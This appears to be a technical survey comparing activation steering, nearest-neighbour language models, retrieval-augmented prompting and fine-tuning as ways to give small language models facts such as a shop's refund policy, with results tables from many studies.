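Zhu and Zhu tested the idea on a full language model, OLMo 3 7B, but only on its attention outputs. They proved that, under certain conditions and with everything else held fixed, changing the activations of one existing token reproduces the effect of an added prompt token on one attention head. In their experiments, the match got worse as the activations at the current position moved away from those used to compute the vector. It also tended to get worse as they added more prompt tokens, and a policy passage has dozens of tokens. They don't claim that steering can reproduce a prompt's effect on a whole model.

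They also steered four models with ordinary average-difference vectors, either at the last prompt token only or at that token and the next four. This often kept much of the effect of steering throughout the answer, with less loss of accuracy on other tasks. Brief steering at the start can therefore affect everything that follows, as a prompt does. Actual prompts worked well for sentiment and politeness, but steering did better at making models refuse harmful requests.

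Researchers can also extract a vector from worked examples. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes how to do this for English-to-Spanish translation. The researcher gives the model prompts with ten correct word pairs, finds the attention heads that matter most for the task, and averages their outputs over 45 such prompts to get a "function vector". Averaging keeps the task, which the prompts share, and tends to lose the details specific to each prompt. A function vector is therefore better suited to a task such as "translate into Spanish" than to a detail such as "30 days".

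Models also differ in how well they respond to a vector added before the MLP. When Adila used one to push a model towards the activations of its fine-tuned version, it worked at many layers in Llama, but hardly at all in Gemma after the first layer. Adding the vector after the MLP worked in Gemma too. Adila says that these experiments are limited and asks whether the bottleneck in Gemma also weakens in-context learning. Prompting was the best method overall for the Gemma-2 models in AxBench, so any such weakness in that family doesn't stop prompts from working.

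The comparison with fine-tuning also has limits. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper et al., 2026) shows that small changes to an MLP's weights and small changes to its input have similar effects, except that changing the input cannot reproduce changes to the MLP's last weight matrix. So the account explains why text in a prompt can act like steering or training, but it doesn't show that an owner can replace one with another.

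### Changing the probabilities directly

Retrieval can also change a model's output without adding text to the prompt. In *Generalization through Memorization* (2019), Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues introduced the nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM. To build its datastore, they ran a model once over a collection of text. For every token, they stored the model's activations just before that token (the key) and the token itself (the value).

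When the model writes, the program takes its current activations and finds the k stored keys closest to them. It then gives each token y a probability based on how often it follows those neighbours, with closer neighbours counting for more:

p_kNN(y) ∝ Σ exp(−distance), over the neighbours whose next token is y

The last step mixes this with the model's own probability:

p = λ · p_kNN + (1 − λ) · p_LM

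Suppose the assistant has written "We give refunds within" and should continue with "30". The model alone gives "30" a probability of 0.02. The search returns five neighbours at equal distances, and "30" comes next in four of them, so p_kNN is 0.8. With λ = 0.25, the result is

p = 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.215

The probability of "30" has risen almost elevenfold, but another token may still be more likely. If the model alone gives "14" a probability of 0.5 and the fifth neighbour also continues with "14", the combined probability of "14" is 0.425, still higher than that of "30". Raising λ to 0.65 would put "30" ahead, at 0.527 against 0.305. Khandelwal and colleagues found 0.25 best when the datastore came from the model's own training text, and 0.65 best when they used a datastore of books to adapt a model trained on Wikipedia.

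"Generalization through Memorization" suggests that retrieval can be a serious substitute for training. A model trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia had a perplexity of 19.59, where lower is better. Retrieving from a datastore of about 3 billion tokens lowered this to 13.73, better than the 15.17 of a model trained on all 3 billion. Retrieval was less effective than training for adapting to a new kind of text. A datastore of books lowered a Wikipedia-trained model's perplexity on books from 34.84 to 20.47, but a model trained on books reached 11.89.

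The method needs access to the model's activations, as activation steering does, and to its output probabilities. It also needs an entry for every token rather than every passage, which comes to 103 million entries for WikiText-103, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles. Cao and colleagues put the storage at nearly 500 GB, even with the smallest GPT-2 model. Compressing each key to 64 bytes, as Khandelwal and colleagues did for their search index, reduces the keys to about 6.6 GB. But calculating distances from the compressed keys instead of the full-precision ones raised perplexity from 16.06 to 16.5. Changing models also requires rebuilding the datastore, because its keys are the old model's activations.

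### What became of kNN-LM

Later work found weaknesses in kNN-LMs that matter for a use like the shop's. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, tested them on tasks ranging from sentiment classification to questions that require several facts. The models did well when recalling a pattern was enough, but had difficulty combining information, even when retrieval was perfect.

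Khandelwal and colleagues had expected the greatest benefit for rare material such as names and facts. *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (Nishida, Morishita and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite for rare tokens in GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The method improved the model's overall perplexity, but for tokens that occurred fewer than about 100,000 times in the datastore, p_kNN was on average lower than the model's own probability. These tokens were usually missing from the neighbours that the search retrieved. A missing token has a p_kNN of zero, so with λ = 0.25 it loses a quarter of its original probability.

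Cao and colleagues compared kNN-LM with other ways of adapting GPT-2 models to WikiText-103. The table gives perplexities.

| Method | GPT2-small (124 million parameters) | GPT2-XL (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.89 | 14.39 |
| Passages in the prompt | 18.46 | 11.21 |
| kNN-LM | 15.62 | 11.30 |
| LoRA | 18.63 | 10.67 |
| Further training of all weights | 14.76 | 10.16 |
| Memory Decoder | 13.36 | 10.93 |

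On the smallest model, kNN-LM did much better than putting passages in the prompt, while on the largest the two were about equal. A very small model may gain more from having its probabilities adjusted directly than from text it has to interpret. These are old models, though, and better perplexity didn't make the model better at other tasks. On nine classification tests, kNN-LM averaged 67.2% and the original model 67.5%.

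Memory Decoder, the last row in the table, replaces the datastore with a small separate model. Cao and colleagues trained this model to produce the probabilities that a nearest-neighbour search would have given, and mixed its output with that of the frozen model. This removes the search and the storage. Running Qwen2.5-1.5B with Memory Decoder took 1.28 times as long as running it alone, compared with 2.17 times for kNN-LM. *MLP Memory* (2025) takes the same approach with a network that reads the main model's activations.

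Lu and colleagues combine two trained memories of this kind with a datastore of questions and answers that an owner can edit. If the system classifies a stored answer as reliable, it gives that answer a weight of 0.8. Since this is more than half, the next token of the stored answer always has the highest probability, so the system copies the answer word for word.

The original kNN-LM now also serves as a research tool. *kNNProxy* (2026) adapts it to detect machine-written text, and *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (2026) uses it to study how well models handle grammar when the words are rare.

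### Which designs leave the model frozen

Some retrieval systems do involve training the language model. DeepMind's RETRO, published in 2022, feeds chunks of retrieved text into the model through additional attention layers. Its developers trained it with retrieval from the start and reported that it matched the perplexity of models about 25 times its size. That result doesn't show that adding search to an existing small model would make it as good as a large one.

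Other developers keep the usual architecture but train the model to make better use of retrieved passages. Lu and colleagues cite HIRAG, which uses instruction tuning, and RAG-RL, which uses reinforcement learning. This training changes the weights, so it can again have the side effects of fine-tuning.

Some recent models also have a lookup memory inside them, such as the large lookup tables in the small Gemma 4 models. Google set the numbers in these tables during training, so the shop can't write a new refund period into them.

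| Design | Language model | What someone must train | How to add a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages in the prompt | Frozen | Nothing, given an existing encoder | Add a passage |
| kNN-LM | Frozen | Nothing | Run the model over the new text and store the entries |
| Memory Decoder, MLP Memory | Frozen | A separate memory module | Retrain the module |
| Mixture-of-Memories | Frozen | Two memories and the parts that select between sources | Add a question and answer |
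| HIRAG, RAG-RL | Further trained | The language model | Add a passage |
| RETRO | Trained with retrieval | The language model | Add text to the datastore |
| Built-in lookup tables | Trained with the tables | The language model and its tables | Train again |

A system built on a frozen language model may still need training. Lu and colleagues needed about 1,800 GPU-hours to train their added module. Such a module still suits an owner who worries about side effects, since switching it off restores the original model. It is less useful to an owner who wants to avoid training because the facts keep changing. The simplest design, which puts passages in the prompt, suits that owner best.

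### What a datastore can hold besides facts

A search program can retrieve any text that might help with a request. The shop could store past messages with approved replies and retrieve those most similar to a new message as worked examples. Bakman and colleagues found that examples in the prompt can also undo some of the damage from fine-tuning.

The shop could also store guidelines, such as "If a product may be dangerous, pass the customer to a colleague." A customer's message about a sparking kettle may share no words with that guideline, so it helps to index guidelines by descriptions of the situations they cover as well as by their wording. Finding the right examples and guidelines doesn't guarantee that they will control the model's manner or its refusals.

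To search a customer's history, the program should first select the records by customer number, because the most similar complaint in the datastore may belong to someone else. It can then rank that customer's orders and messages by relevance.

Earlier corrections are useful when the assistant repeats a mistake. If a colleague changes "refund" to "store credit" in a draft, the shop can save the customer's message with the corrected reply. When a similar message arrives, the system will retrieve the correction, and the model doesn't need retraining.

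Retrieval is risky because a search always returns something, even when nothing in the datastore fits. Lu and colleagues use a small classifier to estimate how likely the retrieved answer is to be correct. Its inputs are the match score, the lead over the second-best match, the number of words the two questions share, whether the other top matches agree, and the probability the model assigns to the start of the answer. If the estimate is too low, the system ignores the datastore and the model answers alone. For the shop, handing the message to a colleague would be safer, since the model alone doesn't know the refund policy.

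## Can a small model use the text it is given?

Small models can usually find an answer that a short passage states plainly. They do worse when the answer depends on comparing details, or when the passage contains no answer. In one recent study, however, retrieval made small models less accurate overall, and even passages known to contain the answer helped only a little. That result depends heavily on how the passages were chosen.

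### A study in which retrieval did harm

In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) tested five models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters. Half of the 1,000 questions were simple factual ones from Natural Questions, and half were from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The models answered with no passages, passages from BM25, passages from an embedding search, or oracle passages. The datastore held 500,000 passages of 100 words, about 2% of English Wikipedia. Pandey gave Llama-3.1-8B only a shorter test, without oracle passages, so the main results cover SmolLM2-360M and three sizes of Qwen2.5.

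Pandey first ran each model without passages. If the model's answer exactly matched the reference answer, ignoring capitals, articles and punctuation, the question counted as "known" for that model, and otherwise as "unknown". For Qwen2.5-7B, 18.5% of the questions were known. Pandey could then measure separately how often passages supplied a missing answer and how often they turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

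By definition, every model starts at 0% on its unknown questions and 100% on its known ones. With passages from the embedding search, Qwen2.5-7B rose to 8.0% on unknown questions and fell to 48.8% on known ones. With oracle passages, it rose to 14.6% on unknown questions and fell to 58.4% on known ones. SmolLM2-360M answered no questions correctly when given passages, but it had only 11 known questions.

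Pandey then sorted the 2,588 wrong answers that the four models gave with oracle passages. Of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers, 61% had no meaningful overlap with the passage, and another 24% were refusals. The 3B model called the Jutland Peninsula "a large body of water" when asked which country it is in. It replied that it could not tell from the context when asked who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*.

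Pandey suggests three reasons why a model might answer a question correctly without a passage but wrongly with one. An instruction to answer from the context may override what the model learned in training, the model may attend too much to the start of a long prompt, or the passage may draw attention away from the question. To illustrate the third, suppose the question has two tokens with a = 1 each in the attention formula from the previous section. If a passage adds 100 irrelevant tokens with a = 0.02 each, they contribute 2 to the sum, and the question's share of attention falls from 100% to 50%. The study doesn't establish which explanation is right.

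### When the harm outweighs the benefit

The overall effect of retrieval depends on how many answers the model already knows. If p is the known share, G the gain on unknown questions and L the loss on known ones, the net change in accuracy is

Δ = (1 − p) · G − p · L

For Qwen2.5-7B with the embedding search, this gives

Δ = 0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 = 6.5 − 9.5 = −3.0 percentage points

Setting Δ to zero gives the known share at which retrieval makes no difference:

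p* = G / (G + L) = 8.0 / (8.0 + 51.2) = 13.5%

Above 13.5%, retrieval does more harm than good, and Qwen2.5-7B was above that threshold. The table shows the same calculation for Pandey's other results, with gains, losses and net changes in percentage points.

| Model | Known share | Passages | Gain on unknown | Loss on known | Net change | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.0% | Embedding search | 4.6 | 64.0 | −1.6 | 6.7% |
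| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.0% | Oracle | 10.0 | 57.0 | +4.0 | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.6% | Embedding search | 6.2 | 53.6 | −1.9 | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.6% | Oracle | 12.8 | 45.6 | +4.9 | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.5% | Embedding search | 8.0 | 51.2 | −3.0 | 13.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.5% | Oracle | 14.6 | 41.6 | +4.2 | 26.0% |

Oracle passages have a positive net effect for all three models. The harm to known answers is large, but the models know few answers without them.

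The formula suggests that retrieval would help the shop. No model learned the shop's refund policy in training, so p is close to zero for questions about it, and retrieval can spoil almost no correct answers. But adding encyclopaedia passages to general-knowledge questions that the model can already answer is risky. The break-even share is only a rough guide, because G and L may also change with the kind of question.

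### Did the oracle passages support the answers?

Pandey chose a passage as the oracle if it contained the answer string, but a passage can contain the string without answering the question. For the question about Jutland, a passage about a Danish football club would qualify if it included the word "Denmark".

The size of the datastore suggests that this happened often. Pandey found an oracle passage for 756 of the 1,000 questions, or 75.6%, in a sample of about 2% of Wikipedia. If m articles state the answer to a question, the chance that a random 2% sample includes at least one of them is

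1 − 0.98ᵐ

With four such articles, the chance is 7.8%, and it takes about 70 to reach 75.6%. The typical question in these sets is unlikely to have 70 articles that answer it, though some facts do appear in that many. Most of the oracle passages therefore probably contained the right words in an unrelated context.

The search results suggest the same thing. Averaged over the two question sets, the embedding search found the answer string in its top 20 passages for 34.4% of questions, so for more than half of the oracle questions, every passage containing the string ranked below 20th. A search can miss a good passage, but it is much more likely to miss one that merely happens to contain the answer string.

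If this is right, some of the recorded failures were sensible replies. Replying that the context doesn't show who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* is correct if the passage only mentions Andrew Lloyd Webber in passing. It would also explain why oracle passages and ordinary search results did similar harm on questions the 1.5B and 3B models could already answer. Pandey concludes that the presence of context causes the harm regardless of its quality, but the two conditions may not have differed much in quality.

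Pandey acknowledges that some oracle passages may contain "incidental answer mentions" and reports that removing the lowest-scoring 15% changed the results by at most one percentage point. That check would not help much if most of the remaining passages had the same problem. The study is better evidence about weak search results than about a small model's ability to read.

### Tests with passages that do support the answer

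Park, Moon and colleagues (2025) took more care over the passages in *MIRAGE*, a benchmark of 7,560 questions and 37,800 Wikipedia passages, with at least one supporting passage per question. A language model judged whether each passage supported the answer, and a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, had to answer correctly using that passage. They also checked that a supporting passage came from the article linked to the question. Three people then reviewed a sample of 100 questions and agreed with the labels 95% of the time on average.

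Before testing models' safety, *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) used 1,000 of these questions to check how well they read. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, which Pandey had also tested, rose from 3.6% without passages to 82.4% with a supporting passage.

The table gives accuracy in percent for both studies. "Mixed" means that the prompt also contained irrelevant passages.

| Study | Model | No passage | Supporting passage | Mixed passages |
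|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 6.6 | 83.0 | 74.2 |
| Park and colleagues | Qwen2-7B | 7.4 | 90.2 | 83.7 |
| Park and colleagues | GPT-4o | 45.8 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
| Indira Saravanan and Fraser | Qwen2.5-7B | 3.6 | 82.4 | 24.1 |
| Indira Saravanan and Fraser | Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5 | 87.8 | 20.4 |
| Indira Saravanan and Fraser | Ministral-3-8B | 4.2 | 84.4 | 28.3 |
| Indira Saravanan and Fraser | Phi-4-14B | 9.6 | 91.9 | 33.3 |

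With a supporting passage, Qwen2-7B came within one point of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Without one, it was 38 points behind.

These gains are probably larger than they would be on ordinary questions, because Park and colleagues kept a question only if Llama-3.1-8B failed without the passage and succeeded with it. This selection favours questions that a small model can answer by reading. Still, a model that did not use the passage would score close to zero on these questions.

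In their results, Llama-2-7B answered 6.60% of the questions correctly without a passage. Adding a supporting passage changed its answers to 0.67% of all questions from right to wrong, so it lost about 10% of its known answers. Its accuracy on unknown questions rose to about 82%. With these figures, the formula above gives a break-even share of 89%, compared with 26% for Qwen2.5-7B with Pandey's oracle passages.

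The results for mixed contexts are harder to interpret. Qwen2-7B lost only 6.5 points when irrelevant passages were added, but the similar Qwen2.5-7B lost 58 in the newer study. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, lost slightly more, so small size is unlikely to be the main cause. Indira Saravanan and Fraser say their mixed contexts retained "a capped amount of answer-bearing evidence". The cap may have removed information the models needed. If it did not, their results would mean that irrelevant passages severely distracted the models on a benchmark where Park and colleagues found little distraction.

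An older study found that much smaller models can also answer questions from short passages. In *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?*, Maekawa, Iso and colleagues (2024) wrote 14,837 questions about facts from Wikipedia and used a separate model to pick the passage that most strongly implied each fact. The passages averaged about 214 characters. With them, Flan-T5-small, which has 60 million parameters, answered 78.1% of the questions correctly. The scoring accepted any reply that contained the right answer.

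Flan-T5-small can still misread the text it is given. One passage described Susanna Wesley as the daughter of Mary White and the mother of Charles Wesley. When asked who Charles Wesley's mother was, the model answered "Mary White". Maekawa and colleagues observe that small models tend to choose a name that appears near the question's words in the passage.

### Other differences between the tests

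Scoring explains part of the gap. Under Pandey's exact-match rule, "The capital of Australia is Canberra" is wrong if the reference answer is "Canberra". The rule can also exaggerate how much a passage harms answers the model already knew. A model may answer "1889" without a passage and "According to the context, the Eiffel Tower was constructed between 1887 and 1889" with one, and the second answer is marked incorrect even though its information is right. Counting such replies as correct would raise Qwen2.5-7B's score on unknown questions from 14.6% to about 21%, still far below 82.4%.

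Pandey also compressed the SmolLM2 and Qwen2.5 models to 4 bits per weight, which may have made them worse at reading. Llama-3.1-8B ran at 16 bits and also did worse with retrieval, falling from 24.0% to between 16.5% and 17.5%. But Pandey never gave it oracle passages and did not run any model at both precisions, so the effect of compression on reading remains unknown.

The wording of the prompt made little difference in the one model that Pandey tested thoroughly. Qwen2.5-3B scored 12.0% when told to answer from the context, 12.5% when told to use the context only if it helped, and 19.5% without passages. However, this model rarely refused to answer. A more permissive prompt might have helped the 7B model, which refused more than three times as often, but Pandey only spot-checked it.

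Finally, splitting questions by the model's own answers exaggerates both the gains and the losses. Suppose that on 100 difficult questions, the model's answers change between right and wrong at random whenever the prompt changes. It gets 50 right on the first run, and these become the known questions. On a second run with a slightly different prompt, it gets 25 of those right and 25 of the others. It seems to have lost half of what it knew, although its overall accuracy hasn't changed. Running the model again with a reworded question and no passages would measure this effect, but Pandey's design doesn't include this run. The net change doesn't have this problem, because it is the difference in overall accuracy.

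The choice of passages is probably the most important of these differences, since neither the scoring nor the prompts seem enough to explain a gap of almost 70 points in the same model.

### Where small models still misread

A small model that answers direct questions well may still fail to apply a policy. One of Park and colleagues' examples asks which age group was the largest in a village. The passage gives 14.6% for people in their twenties, 14.1% for thirties, 18.2% for forties and 15.7% for fifties, but the model chose people in their twenties. The shop's assistant has to make the same kind of comparison to see that 41 days is more than 30.

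Models can also overlook exceptions in the text they are given. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a model had to extract prices from the rate tables of three meeting-room rental companies. One table had notes that changed the price, but the model returned the basic fee. No model reached 90% accuracy on this benchmark. GPT-5 scored 87.2%, while Llama-3.1-8B and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 were among the weaker models.

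Very small models also tend to answer when they should decline. *Agri-Query* (2025) tested models on questions about an agricultural machine's manual, including some that the manual could not answer. With a search that combined keywords and embeddings, Llama 3.2 3B reached 85% accuracy and correctly declined about 81% of the unanswerable questions. Llama 3.2 1B reached 50% accuracy and declined only about 20% of them. For a shop, an invented policy could be worse than a failure to find a real one.

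Size alone does not predict these failures. *Benchmarking Small Language Models and Small Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested how well models classify computer log messages by severity. With retrieval, Qwen3-0.6B reached 88.1% and Gemma3-1B 85.3%. The larger Qwen3-1.7B scored 43.3% with a few fixed examples in the prompt but 29.0% with retrieval, and Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning got nothing right. These results give an owner reason to test the exact model, prompt and task before relying on retrieval.

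A correct answer doesn't prove that the model used the passage. In *CARE-RAG* (2025), a test on clinical questions, several models were almost perfect on multiple-choice questions but varied widely in how well the context supported their reasoning. Another language model judged that support, so those judgements are uncertain. The shop could check this more simply by changing "30 days" to "20 days" in a test copy of the policy and seeing whether the replies change.

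### Retrieving only when the model needs it

If retrieval does its harm by spoiling answers the model would otherwise get right, a system could search only on questions the model would otherwise get wrong. If the system identified those questions perfectly, Qwen2.5-7B would keep its correct answers and gain 0.815 × 8.0 = 6.5 points in Pandey's test, instead of losing 3.0.

An imperfect method could also help. Let r be the share of unknown questions for which the system searches, and f the share of known questions for which it searches by mistake. The net change is then

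Δ = 6.5r − 9.5f

If r is 90% and f is 30%, accuracy rises by 3.0 points. Retrieval breaks even when f is about 69% of r. This assumes that gains and losses are the same for the selected questions as for the rest.

It is hard to tell which questions a model doesn't already know the answer to. Telling Qwen2.5-3B to use the context only if it helped did not work, as described above. Asking a small model how sure it is may not work either, because the small Qwen3.5 models often answered wrongly instead of declining.

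Maekawa and colleagues instead used the popularity of a fact to decide when to retrieve text. They counted how often the introductions of Wikipedia articles mention an entity together with a given relation, such as a person and the university they attended. Their system retrieved text for rare facts and relied on the model's memory for common ones. This improved accuracy by 10.1% with GPT-3.5 and 8.1% with GPT-4. Both are large models that can answer many questions correctly from memory, and retrieved text could make some of those answers wrong. Small models in the same study usually gained from retrieval on both rare and common facts, so they have less need to retrieve selectively.

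The shop can use a simple rule to decide when to search. Questions about its refunds, prices and deliveries always trigger a search, while a greeting doesn't.

### Fewer and better passages

More passages raise the chance that one contains the answer, but they also add irrelevant text. Park and colleagues varied the number of passages and the embedding model used for the search. The table gives the percentage of questions that Llama-2-7B answered correctly both with the supporting passage alone and with the search results.

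| Embedding model | 1 passage | 3 passages | 5 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 35.3 | 46.4 | 46.2 |
| BGE-Base | 57.2 | 61.2 | 58.9 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 64.8 | 66.2 | 63.0 |

Three passages worked best with every embedding model. Going from three to five raised NV-Embed-v2's recall from 92.6% to 96.4%, but Llama-2-7B's results fell by about three points and GPT-4o's hardly changed. Better search mattered more than the number of passages. With three passages, replacing Contriever with NV-Embed-v2 added almost 20 points.

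Reranking is another way to select better passages. The system retrieves a longer list, scores each passage again with a more accurate model, and keeps the best. *Pocket RAG* (2026) tested this on 200 multiple-choice questions about psychological first aid. Gemma3 1B scored 73.0% alone, 77.0% with ordinary retrieval and 89.5% with reranking. Llama3 1B rose from 31.0% to 37.3% and then to 57.0%. For both models, reranking added about three times as many percentage points as ordinary retrieval had. The choice of model also matters, since Llama3 1B with reranking was still less accurate than Gemma3 1B alone.

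For small models, these gains are a better reason to invest in search than Pandey's conclusion suggests. They also leave the language model frozen.

### Training the model to read passages

Developers can also train a model to use retrieved text. An early example is Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *RA-DIT*, who worked at Meta. They took examples from 20 datasets, including dialogue, question answering and summaries. For most of them, they retrieved three passages and put each in front of the instruction to make three separate training examples. The loss for an instruction xᵢ, its answer yᵢ and the passages cᵢⱼ is

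L = −Σᵢ Σⱼ log p(yᵢ | cᵢⱼ, xᵢ; θ)

The model has to produce the right answer whether or not the passage is useful, so training rewards it for using passages that support the answer and ignoring irrelevant ones. In some reading exercises the correct reply was "I don't know", and the trained model tended to say this when the search returned a wrong passage. The researchers also trained the search model to prefer passages that made the right answer more likely.

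Lin and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the same tasks without retrieved passages, to separate the benefit of practice at reading them from the benefit of fine-tuning in general. The figures below are average scores over six tasks for a 65-billion-parameter Llama model with ten retrieved passages.

| Model | No examples in the prompt | Five examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.3 | 56.6 |
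| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47.8 | 55.6 |
| Fine-tuning with retrieved passages | 51.0 | 55.8 |

Training with passages raised the score by 6.7 points when the prompt contained no examples. With five examples, the original model did slightly better than either trained version, so examples in the prompt may give much of the same benefit without changing any weights. But this model is far too large to count as small, and a small model may learn less from examples in its prompt. Lin and colleagues also report that the training helped their 7- and 13-billion-parameter models even more.

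Pandey recommends a similar method, RAFT, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024. RAFT trains a model on a particular subject with a mix of relevant and distracting documents. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) adds a way to measure how strongly a passage distracts a given model. The paper uses this measure to find harder distractors, then fine-tunes models on them to make the models more robust.

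*Models for minimalist RAG* (2026) applies this kind of training to B1ade-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, using tasks that require reasoning from a supplied context. When given context, B1ade-1B reached 81.8% exact match on PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure subjects, compared with 74.8% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The two models differ in more than this training, so the seven-point gap doesn't isolate its effect. B1ade-1B also avoided the complete failures of most other models below 2 billion parameters, which sometimes repeated the context or used the wrong answer format. But it scored only 51.1% on FEVER, a test of whether evidence supports a claim.

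If the shop trains its own model in this way, the model is no longer frozen, and the side effects of fine-tuning can return. But the shop has to teach the model only once how to use the text it is given. The refund period stays in the datastore, and changing it from 30 days to 14 still takes one edit. The shop can also avoid this training by choosing a model whose developer has already done it and leaving the weights unchanged.

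## Does retrieval supply facts better than fine-tuning?

In the first careful comparisons, retrieval supplied facts to small models far better than fine-tuning did. It still does for models below about 2 billion parameters, and remains the safer choice for facts that change often. For models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and texts that stay the same, training has matched retrieval since 2025, but usually only after researchers rewrote the source text hundreds or thousands of times.

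### Why one sentence is not enough

Suppose the shop sells a kettle called the K2 for £34. A datastore needs only one sentence to hold this fact: "The K2 kettle costs £34." If the search finds that sentence, the model can read the price from its prompt, however the customer worded the question.

Fine-tuning on the same sentence raises the probability of "£34" after the words "The K2 kettle costs". It helps little when a customer asks "Which kettle can I get for £34?", because the model then has to recall the name from the price, and the training sentence gives the name first. Berglund and colleagues (2023) called this the reversal curse. A model that learns "A is B" often can't recall that B is A.

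Training a model repeatedly on the same sentence mostly makes it better at reciting that sentence. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) measured how much it helps to vary the text. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on Wikipedia articles containing the answers to 3,449 questions about obscure facts, then asked the questions without providing the articles. The model answered 7.4% correctly before training and 15.9% after repeated training on the articles themselves. The score was 25.7% with paraphrases of the articles, 47.9% with generated questions and answers, and 66.3% with a more varied set of rewritings, called Active Reading.

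The researchers think variety explains why some of the three rewriting methods worked better than others, since the more effective methods generally produced less repetitive text. Missing facts don't explain the differences, because each method produced about 4 billion words and most of the answers appeared in the text from every method.

### The first comparisons

Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, tested three 7-billion-parameter models on existing and new knowledge. For existing knowledge, they used multiple-choice questions on anatomy, astronomy, biology, chemistry and prehistory, which the models' original training had probably covered. They either trained each model further on Wikipedia articles about the subject or let it retrieve passages from those articles. They tested each model on each subject with and without worked examples in the prompt, which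 gave 30 comparisons. Average accuracy rose from 54.0% to 55.4% with fine-tuning and to 60.1% with retrieval, and retrieval scored higher than fine-tuning in 28 of the 30 comparisons. The retrieval scores use the best number of passages in each case, so they somewhat overstate retrieval's advantage.

The test of new knowledge used 910 questions that GPT-4 wrote about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the models' training data ended. The table gives accuracy in percent.

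| Model | No addition | Retrieval | Fine-tuning on the text | Fine-tuning with ten paraphrases | Ten paraphrases and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 87.5 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 83.0 |
| Llama-2 7B | 35.3 | 58.5 | 21.9 | 39.2 | 52.0 |
| Orca-2 7B | 45.6 | 87.6 | 51.1 | 56.6 | 82.6 |

Ordinary fine-tuning hardly helped Mistral and lowered Llama-2's accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing. Adding paraphrases helped all three models, and accuracy kept rising with the number of paraphrases. Ovadia and colleagues concluded that a model learns a new fact only after training on text that repeats it in many ways. Even with ten paraphrases, the fine-tuned models scored 19 to 31 points lower than retrieval.

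This test suited retrieval because GPT-4 wrote each question from a single passage in the datastore. But many of the questions a shop receives can also be answered from a single passage.

Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2024), in *Fine Tuning vs. Retrieval Augmented Generation for Less Popular Knowledge*, extended the comparison to twelve models with 80 million to 11.3 billion parameters. The questions asked for simple facts, such as the city where someone was born, and many concerned obscure subjects. As an oracle passage, each model received the summary at the top of the subject's Wikipedia article. For fine-tuning, another model wrote questions and answers from the same summaries, and the researchers trained on these with a memory-saving form of LoRA. These are the results in percent for six of the models on PopQA:

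| Model | Parameters | Neither | Fine-tuning | Oracle passage | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-small | 80 million | 2.7 | 7.3 | 47.5 | 61.4 |
| StableLM2 | 1.6 billion | 17.0 | 21.8 | 76.1 | 82.1 |
| MiniCPM | 2 billion | 14.2 | 15.5 | 69.4 | 75.9 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 21.5 | 30.7 | 80.3 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3 | 8 billion | 32.5 | 32.8 | 81.3 | 81.5 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 11.3 billion | 11.3 | 15.9 | 75.2 | 75.0 |

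StableLM2 scored 55.7% with one passage from an ordinary embedding search instead of the oracle passage, still far above the 21.8% it reached through fine-tuning alone.

Soudani and colleagues also sorted the subjects by how often people viewed their Wikipedia pages. Retrieval's lead over fine-tuning was widest for the least-viewed subjects. Fine-tuning helped at every level of popularity, and for Mistral and Llama-3 it helped most with the least-known subjects. The search programs were better at finding the right passage for obscure subjects, probably because fewer other passages resemble it. For the best-known subjects, the models seemed able to answer from memory despite a poor passage. Few subjects are more obscure than a shop's own stock, so these results favour retrieval there.

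Combining the two methods helped small models more often than large ones. Fine-tuning plus a passage beat the passage alone in 20 of 21 tests for models of up to 3 billion parameters, but in only 5 of 15 for models of 7 billion or more. The kind of fine-tuning also mattered. Full fine-tuning raised StableLM2's score without a passage to 25.7%, slightly more than LoRA did, but the model lost much of its ability to use a passage, and its score with one fell from 76.1% to 32.5%.

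Soudani and colleagues got a similar benefit without training by having a program pick the most relevant sentence from the retrieved passages and repeat it at the start of the prompt. They report that this beat every combination that involved fine-tuning.

### Training on rewritten text

Ovadia and colleagues stopped at ten paraphrases, but later researchers have generated much more text. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) calls the approach synthetic continued pretraining. A language model expands a small collection of documents into a much larger one. The target model then trains on the larger collection by predicting each next token, as in its original training. For the K2, the first model might write a conversation between two customers, a comparison with other kettles, and a question that starts from the price.

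In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used seven fixed prompts to have Qwen2.5-7B rewrite 200 Wikipedia passages as training text. The prompts ask for key concepts, a mind map, implications, probing questions with answers, a case study, a discussion between two readers, and a teacher-style explanation. The model produced 3,200 new versions of each passage, totaling 120 million tokens, or 4,000 times the original text. After training on them, the same model correctly answered 91.3% of 974 questions without the passages in its prompt. It had answered 31.3% before training, and it answered 91.4% with the original passages in its prompt.

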